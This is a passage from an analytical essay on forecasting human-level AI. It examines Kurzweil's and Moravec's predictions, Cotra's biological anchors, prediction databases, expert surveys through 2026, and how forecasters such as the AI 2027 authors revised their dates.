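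These percentages don't account for how hard each prediction was to make. Among his predictions for 2019, volunteers rated most accurate the one that the human underclass would still be an issue. He also predicted successfully that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did, which was much harder to foresee in 1999. Every volunteer who judged his claim that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available called it false. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent was impressive for such specific predictions ten years ahead. They were much less impressed by how he marked his own predictions, which suggested that he was not learning from his mistakes.

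### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. According to *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets a much harder test than Turing did. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

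Under the ranking rule, a computer that the judges could not tell from a person would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places, so it would come in the top two only about half the time. Ties would help it slightly. Kurzweil can call for extra sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, so a good machine could have more than one chance.

The bet is still open. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil did not accept the chatbot Eugene Goostman as a winner. GPT-4.5's success in 2025 would not have settled the bet either, because the conversations lasted only five minutes. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) collects public forecasts of the result, and in September 2025 its 524 forecasters together gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

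Kurzweil has said that if a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033, Kapor will win the money but Kurzweil's vision of the future will have been "essentially correct". That is reasonable if his forecast is compared with those of people who expected it to take centuries. But he chose 2029, and that date means little if he can add four years after it has passed.

### Whether hardware is the bottleneck

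In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), Moravec openly stated the hidden premise that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. His evidence came from robot vision. At a million instructions a second, programs could follow a white line. At 10 million, they could guide a missile by tracking patches in an image, and at 100 million, they could steer a van along a road. He added that most AI researchers had worked for decades with computers that ran at about a million instructions a second, which could explain their slow progress.

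Robin Hanson questioned whether the researchers' hardware mattered so much. Moravec replied on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that only a few projects, such as those on chess, had access to supercomputers, because most of the machines went to weapons laboratories and codebreakers. Later events partly support Moravec. Researchers had worked out the main way of training neural networks by the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after 2012, when people trained them on fast graphics chips.

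Moravec's argument from chess is weaker. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the computing power he attributed to a human brain, yet it roughly matched Garry Kasparov. Moravec said this fit his estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the result does little to support his estimate.

Chess also shows how much the program matters. In 2020 the astronomer Michael Hippke calculated that a modern chess program could play at Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994. Adequate hardware was therefore available three years before Deep Blue won, but nobody knew how to write a program that played that well on it.

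The brain's computing power also doesn't show how much a machine needs, because the two may do the same job in different ways. A desk calculator can outdo a person at arithmetic with less computing power than a brain has. Moravec gave the extreme example of William Shanks, who spent years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand and made a mistake at the 528th. In 1989, a computer produced more than a billion digits.

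Moravec and Kurzweil also based their dates on the wrong computer price. Moravec argued in 1998 that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when human labor was so cheap, so AI would have to wait for $1,000 machines. Yet in the same paper he predicted that companies would train programs on large computers and copy the results into many smaller ones, which is roughly what happened. Because a company can sell copies of a trained model to millions of customers, OpenAI could justify spending more than $100 million on training GPT-4.

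### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more elaborate version of the method. Unlike Moravec, who had estimated the computing power needed to run an AI, she estimated how much it would take to train one. She focused on "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The smallest was the computing a brain does while a child grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. The largest was all the computing done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Other estimates, based on how much data a neural network of roughly human size might need, fell between these two. She gave each anchor a weight, then estimated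 how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and company spending would grow.

Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI was at first about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15 to 35 per cent. She did so partly because she had come to think AI would be transformative if it could automate AI research, even if it could not yet do many other jobs. She also thought training might need less computing than she had assumed.

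Cotra's largest anchor was 100,000 trillion times her smallest. The smallest, to which she had given a weight of only 5 per cent, was too low for the methods of the time. By 2023 OpenAI had used more than 10²⁴ operations to train GPT-4, which could not do everything an educated adult can. Her use of probabilities improved on extending a single trend line to a single estimate of the brain's computing power, but much of the answer still came from her judgement about the weights.

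In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that evolution and brains use computing so differently from AI programs that their totals are almost no guide to how much a program needs. His objection is strongest against using one anchor as a best guess. Cotra's range of anchors accounts for some of this uncertainty, but not for the possibility that a discovery makes them all irrelevant.

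### How much comes from better algorithms

Moravec's line tracked only hardware, but better algorithms can achieve the same result with less of it. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) put the improvement at about sixfold a year. Hardware performance that doubles every 18 months grows only about 1.6-fold a year.

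This changes the calculations in the earlier table. Suppose an AI needs a thousand times as much computing as a laboratory can afford. Faster hardware alone would close the gap in 15 years. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, it would take a little over four years, and if they improved sixfold a year, about three. For a billionfold gap, the times would be 45, 13 and 9 years.

These calculations assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, which is less certain than the hardware trend. Chip manufacturers publish prices and speeds, but researchers have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing models that differ in size, data and training. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones, so part of the apparent progress in algorithms may depend on having more hardware. Research on algorithms also uses computing power, so a shortage of chips could slow both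 trends. AI that found better algorithms by itself could bring the date forward without any new chips.

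## What collections of AI predictions and expert surveys show

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. If that were true, forecasters in 1970 would have named dates near 1990, and forecasters in 2010 would have named dates near 2030. The most famous forecasters may not be typical, so to check, researchers have collected many published predictions and surveyed experts.

### The 2012 database

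Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke in 2012 on a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled from publications since 1950. The database held 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year. He took the middle of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median when a source reported several experts. Under these rules, Kurzweil's 1990 range of 2020 to 2070 would become 2045. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for something slightly below human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

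Interpreting phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, because they can mean either a range or a deadline. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong says he included his own 2007 guess of 2207, which he no longer believed.

Of the 95 forecasts, 34 (36 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, a noticeable cluster for a ten-year window. But forecasts commonly differed by fifty years.

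Armstrong and Sotala also made two comparisons, both with serious flaws. They reported that experts and non-experts made predictions in almost the same way, with 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts placing AI 16 to 25 years away. They also found a similar pattern in the 15 forecasts that had already failed, so they suspected that newer forecasts shared the same faults.

### The misread column

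Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public database had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each forecaster arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight entries. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Minsky, was classed as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were each classed as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others.

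Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, and in 2017 MIRI, the institute that had paid for the database, added a warning to the paper. Sotala argued that experts' predicted dates were still unreliable because experts disagreed widely, many of their past predictions had failed, and the subject offered little of the feedback people need to learn good judgment. These are good reasons to distrust the dates, but they don't show that experts know no more than anyone else.

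Armstrong then repeated the count with four groups. The first row covers AGI researchers, who work directly towards artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

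Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others". But this range spans about fifteen years and contains the same share of forecasts as the ten-year range did in 2012, so the clustering looks weaker. The groups also differ considerably, although each is small.

### Why failed forecasts tend to be short

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler fault in the comparison with failed forecasts. Suppose thirty people make forecasts in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010. Each time, ten predict human-level AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30 years. By 2012 no human-level AI has arrived, and somebody counts the failed forecasts.

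| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 failed |
| 1990 | 10 failed | 10 failed | Still open |
| 2000 | 10 failed | Still open | Still open |
| 2010 | Still open | Still open | Still open |

Half of the 60 failures are ten-year forecasts, compared with a third of all the forecasts. Failed forecasts should therefore tend to cover shorter time spans than the whole collection, even if forecasters never change their habits. Armstrong and Sotala found similar time spans in both groups, which suggests, if anything, that habits had changed. Their comparison included only 15 failures, so the similarity could also be due to chance.

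Comparing old forecasts directly with new ones is a better approach. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cuts the 95 forecasts to 65. It removes duplicates, survey results that had been counted as single forecasts, and repeated forecasts by one person within ten years, and it adds a few missing forecasts. In the revised set, forecasters before and after 2000 chose similar horizons, as the joke that AI is always 20 years away implies. But the median horizon was 30 years, and most of the forecasts came from a single twenty-year period. All six forecasts from before 1980 had horizons below the median, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. The earliest forecasters seem to have been unusually optimistic.

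### The Maes–Garreau law

Another popular theory is that forecasters expect what they predict to happen just within their own lifetimes. In a 1993 talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab discussed people who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She compared the dates they had predicted for this with the years they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the dates matched for every one of them.

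Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. He reported that Maes had not kept her data, so he collected singularity predictions himself. In half of them, the forecaster would live to see the event if he lived to 100. That is weak support for a law about "most favorable predictions", and living to 100 is a generous assumption. Kurzweil, for example, will be 97 in 2045.

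Armstrong and Sotala tested the strict claim that forecasters expect AI at about the time they expect to die. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the claim were true, a 30-year-old would also name a date nearly thirty years further off than a 60-year-old would. But AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how far off their predicted dates were.

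Kelly's own version is looser, since it requires only that the event come before the forecaster dies. A 30-year-old who expects AI in 20 years fits his version but counts against the strict one. The 2012 test does not refute the looser version, but that version explains very little, because any young person who expects AI within a few decades will fit it, whether or not the thought of death influenced the date.

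### Who gets into a collection

Forecasts that influence one another are weaker evidence than independent ones. In 2016 Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, largely on internet mailing lists, and 23 by people the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser counts 29 remaining forecasts, which would make 75 in all, so he probably meant 19.) Kruel's interviewees included a historian and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, but they answered much the same questions at nearly the same time.

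The search may have favoured forecasts from some circles. The institute that commissioned it had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the institute's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the circle of 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspected that people with other contacts, such as machine-learning researchers, would have found different forecasts. The search found only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec, so the collection is a poor guide to what forecasters have "always" said.

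People with exciting views are also more likely to publish them. Suppose that 100 researchers expect human-level AI in about 20 years and 300 expect it in about 60. If half of the 100 publish their forecasts but only 5% of the 300 do, there will be 50 short published forecasts and 15 long ones. More than three-quarters of the published forecasts will be for about 20 years, although only a quarter of the researchers expect human-level AI that soon. The same thing could happen every decade with different people, so that the published date kept moving later even if nobody ever changed their mind.

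This bias appears to exist, though it is probably smaller than in the example. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates and the rest roughly agreed. The typical difference was about a decade. The mix of people also affects the results. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

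### Half a century of surveys

Surveys reduce the bias because the organisers choose whom to ask. But many people don't reply, and the questions vary from survey to survey. The table lists the main surveys.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | Unknown | Show intelligence at adult human level | About 2022 |
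| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | 22% | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 machine-learning researchers | 17% | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 15% | The same | 2047 |
| 2026 | A panel of AI experts | Not given | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

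The first date is the median answer to a multiple-choice question that did not ask for probabilities. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the AI researcher Donald Michie published the 1972 results but may not have run the poll. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. The form offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, so many respondents might have said 30 if they could, and the median would not show it.

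These answers show that not every early researcher expected success within twenty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observed that almost three-quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. The 50-year deadline then passed in 2022 without a machine that could match an adult across the full range of intellectual work, so the 42 per cent who expected a longer wait were right. If the AI models of 2026 have reached the human level, the respondents who chose 50 years were also close, missing by only about four years.

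A much more sceptical audience met at Dartmouth College in 2006, fifty years after the original workshop. The organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent said more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said never. The word "every" may have contributed to their scepticism, since it could be read to include emotion or consciousness.

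### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a question about behaviour that avoided familiar terms that might put some people off. Each respondent gave the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

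The date of 2040 depends heavily on who was surveyed. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from participants in AGI conferences, whose median was 2040, and 43 from participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, whose median was 2048. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted these meetings, so two-thirds of the responses came from people who knew them or their events. Members of a Greek AI association and the most-cited authors in AI both had a median of 2050, but only 26 of about 250 Greek members and 29 of the 100 top authors replied.

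The average date was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the average up. The median is a better summary, but it can hide how much respondents disagreed.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most to such a machine. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48 per cent of respondents, and artificial neural networks came fourth, with 40 per cent. Within ten years, large neural networks dominated the field. Most respondents had not chosen the approach that would matter most, which gives some reason to doubt that they could predict when it would produce results.

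### Tasks and occupations

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the largest series of surveys that repeat the same questions. They invited authors from leading AI conferences and journals, and offered payment so that people without strong opinions would also reply. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50 per cent.

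One group of respondents was asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be technically possible, whether or not employers adopted it, and excluded jobs such as jury service, where being human is part of what the role requires.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
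|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two dates should be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that did every task better than people could presumably do every occupation. The wording before each question may explain part of the gap. The occupations group first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job that would be among the last automated, which probably brought difficult cases to mind. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

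The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. In 2023 some respondents named the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50 per cent, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years. The summary "AI experts expect human-level AI by 2047" therefore omits 2040, 2057 and 2116, which the same survey also supports.

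Reviewers can also mix up the survey questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) correctly warns that wording changes the results, but it attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, to the dates from Grace and colleagues. This makes the event that Grace and colleagues asked about sound much easier to achieve than it is.

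### Changed minds and changed questions

The predicted date moved from 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey to 2061 in the 2016 survey, but the standard was higher in 2016. Respondents to the first survey predicted when AI could carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Those in 2016 predicted when it could do every task better and more cheaply than any worker. The later date therefore does not show that experts became more pessimistic while neural networks were improving quickly. The respondents also differed, and the blog Slate Star Codex considered the 352 in 2016 a better cross-section of the field.

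The survey questions were the same in 2016 and 2022, and the predicted date for machines being able to do every task moved only one year earlier. The horizon therefore shrank from 45 years to 38. This is evidence against the joke that the date is always the same number of years away, since it would then have moved six years later. But in the same surveys, the predicted date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later, which is the opposite result.

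Opinion changed most clearly between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The forecast date for every task moved 13 years closer, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years closer. Grace and colleagues had added four publication venues to the original two, but respondents from the original venues gave answers very similar to the rest, so the larger sample probably doesn't explain the shift. The two surveys used separate samples, and most people did not reply in either year. Opinion in the field moved, but the figures don't measure how many individuals changed their minds.

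Between the two surveys, the expected dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, came only one year closer on average. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023. It is hard to see why the expected date for machines to do every task should come 13 years closer when the dates for individual tasks barely changed. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents had thought a great deal about when machines would become smarter than people, so many of the distant dates may have been quick reactions to the news.

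The respondents' expectations about mathematics were already badly wrong by 2026. They thought AI would write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Even if AI could have written the novel in 2023, they would not have expected the mathematics until the 2040s.

### The 2026 panel

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the latest large survey of dates. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent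 of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance. Assuming it happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. News reports are likely to drop the assumption, but without it the experts' date for an even chance is later. Multiplying their figures by 80 per cent gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, which puts an even chance in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

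The 2023 forecast of 2047 and the 2026 forecast of 2050 used different definitions, so the later date is not evidence that experts became more cautious. The new definition is easier to meet in that it leaves out physical work and allows a more expensive machine, but it also requires most of the panel to agree, which could take years after the machine exists. The institute had not asked the panel for an AGI date before 2026, so it has no earlier answer to compare.

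The institute did repeat another question, which asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered it in mid-2025 and again nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the people and the wording were the same, this is the best evidence in any of these surveys that individuals changed their minds. Most changed their answers only slightly, and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than a point.

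Progress has been faster than some of the panel's short-term forecasts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would need. In April 2026 the longest tasks that a model could complete with 80 per cent success took an expert about 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

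*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. But the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent.

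## How forecasters changed their claims when dates passed

Most surveys question different people each time, so they can't follow one forecaster past a missed date. The published records of individual forecasters can, and they contain seven kinds of revision:

- Moving the date later. Kurzweil moved his forecast of rapidly rising life expectancy from 2011 to 2029.
- Widening the range. McCarthy, who reportedly set out in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, said in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years".
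- Shrinking the claim. Many researchers who had hoped for general intelligence in the 1960s turned in the 1970s to narrow expert systems.
- Reinterpreting the event as fulfilled. Kurzweil counted clothes with pockets for gadgets as computers embedded in clothing.
- Replacing a date with a probability. In 1962 Good gave 1978 for machines that design better machines. Three years later he wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" by the end of 2000.
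- Falling silent. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote a story with two endings, in one of which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Their next forecast gave no date for this, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.
- Moving the date closer. In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

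When forecasters leave out an earlier claim, it is hard to tell whether they have abandoned it. The later forecast by Kokotajlo and his colleagues covered what AI would be able to do, so they may have left out human extinction without changing their minds about it. Other changes only look like revisions. For example, Turing estimated about 50 years in 1950 and at least 100 years in 1952, but these estimates were for tests of different difficulty.

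### What a reasonable revision looks like

A forecaster who revises a date should keep the definition of the event, give the old forecast beside the new one, and say which part of the earlier reasoning was wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) is a good example ("SWE" is software engineering). Its author had expected AI progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025 and now expected it to be faster. The author also identified an error in an earlier estimate, which was that models could manage tasks about four times as long as METR's software tests suggested when the results were easy to check, whereas the ratio seemed to be about twenty.

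Forecasters should also be as ready to move a date earlier as later. Anyone who can already tell that new evidence will justify a later date next year should change the date now. A long run of changes in one direction therefore suggests that each change was too small, although a forecaster can reasonably move a date later just because time has passed without the event.

### The arithmetic of waiting

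Suppose an event has about a 3.5 per cent chance of happening each year until it happens. The chance of 20 years passing without it is 0.965²⁰, or about one half, so the median wait is about 20 years. If those 20 years pass without the event, the yearly chance is unchanged, so the median wait is still about 20 years. Someone who said "about twenty years" in 1956, 1976 and 1996 could therefore have held the same belief throughout without reasoning badly.

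But nobody in 1956 knew the hazard rate. One simple way to allow for this is to set the chance that the event does not happen within t years at 20/(20 + t), which again makes the median wait in 1956 20 years. If the event has not happened by 1976, the chance of waiting at least another u years is 40/(40 + u), so the median remaining wait is 40 years. If it still has not happened by 2026, that chance is 90/(90 + u), and the median remaining wait is 90 years.

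| Year, with no arrival so far | Median wait at a known 3.5% a year | Median date | Median wait if the rate is unknown | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 20 years | 1976 | 20 years | 1976 |
| 1976 | 20 years | 1996 | 40 years | 2016 |
| 2026 | 20 years | 2046 | 90 years | 2116 |

The wait grows because each year without success makes it more likely that human-level AI is a hard problem. If it had been an easy one, somebody would probably have solved it by 1976. In this formula, the chance of success in the coming year falls from about 5 per cent in 1956 to about 1 per cent in 2026.

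These figures apply if forecasters learn nothing except that the event has not happened. In practice they also see progress, which can shorten the expected wait. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 10 per cent chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1 per cent chance. The median wait is about 17 years. After ten years without success, the probability that the problem is easy has fallen to 28 per cent and the median remaining wait has risen to 38 years. Researchers then achieve a partial result that is ten times as likely if the problem is easy as if it is hard. The probability that it is easy rises to 79 per cent and the median remaining wait falls to about 9 years.

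Progress is good evidence that human-level AI is near only if that progress would have been much less likely with human-level AI far away. Early programs that played draughts and proved theorems were not good evidence, because engineers could write them when human-level AI was still many decades away.

A forecaster who was certain of one date needs a new argument once that date has passed. A forecast that gives 1967 a probability of 100 per cent gives every later year a probability of zero, so it cannot be used to calculate a new date. Forecasters who spread the probability over many years can calculate a new date from the same forecast, but the forecast becomes less credible the longer the event fails to occur. At a constant 3.5 per cent a year, the chance of seventy years without the event was only about 8 per cent, so by 2026 anyone who had relied on that rate should have doubted it.

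### *AI 2027* and the dates that followed

The AI Futures Project has left an unusually full record of its revisions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, has AI taking over all programming early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work, thought 2027 was the most likely year. But his median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That article suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

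The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to the years before 2027, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 10 per cent to 2029, and spreads the other 45 per cent thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50 per cent. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to correct them. A different title could have prevented much of the confusion.

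AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs the earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The first two dates are rough because he had only given probabilities for 2040. His co-author Eli Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. In 2022, Lifland admitted he had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests of AI models. Both men kept moving their dates earlier for years, so they had probably been revising them too slowly.

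The table gives their medians for AGI from then on. The project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Two models of progress in programming |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to a model; no large jumps in ability |
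| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in the tasks AI could complete |

In one of the models in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland's median date for an AI better than the best human programmers was 2027, with an 80 per cent chance that it would come between 2025 and 2039. An update in May 2025 moved the median to 2029 and widened the range to between 2026 and 2052. The project later apologised for not announcing the change.

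Lifland also cited "downlift", evidence that AI could slow programmers down. In a METR trial published that July, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, though they thought the tools had made them faster. Kokotajlo mentioned a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought AI might by then complete half of the tasks that take a person eight hours. Instead, the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days but without very large jumps.

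In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. The Irish Examiner, for example, contrasted an earlier date of 2027 with a new one in the early 2030s for AI that could program by itself. The project complained that such articles compared the year it had previously considered most likely with a new median. The articles also attributed to Kokotajlo the later dates that the project's website displayed by default, but those dates came from Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later since April 2025.

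In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to 75 per cent in July. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a test of software repairs in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the predicted 85. In the scenario, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65 per cent of that speed, it would start after 32 months and end after 51, lasting from late 2027 to mid-2029.

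Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which predicts when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had done well on them. They now thought the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of the five and a half they had estimated before.

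Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement. He had thought an AI would need to succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. That change shortens his forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, so a good part of his revision came from his impression of the model rather than from a measurement.

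FutureSearch, whose forecasters had given the most cautious dates alongside *AI 2027*, also looked back at the scenario after a year. They had first found it far-fetched, but many of its details now seemed "scarily close" to reality.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what length of task, if any, corresponded to fully automated programming. They kept task length as a measure but added AI companies' revenue and how much AI sped up the companies' programmers. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

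### The sharp shortening of November 2026

Less than three months later, the project made a much larger change after METR reported on research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

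In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. This speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

They then forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They extended recent trends in several ways and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also took the simulated futures from their old model, kept only those that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027.

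All the authors now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

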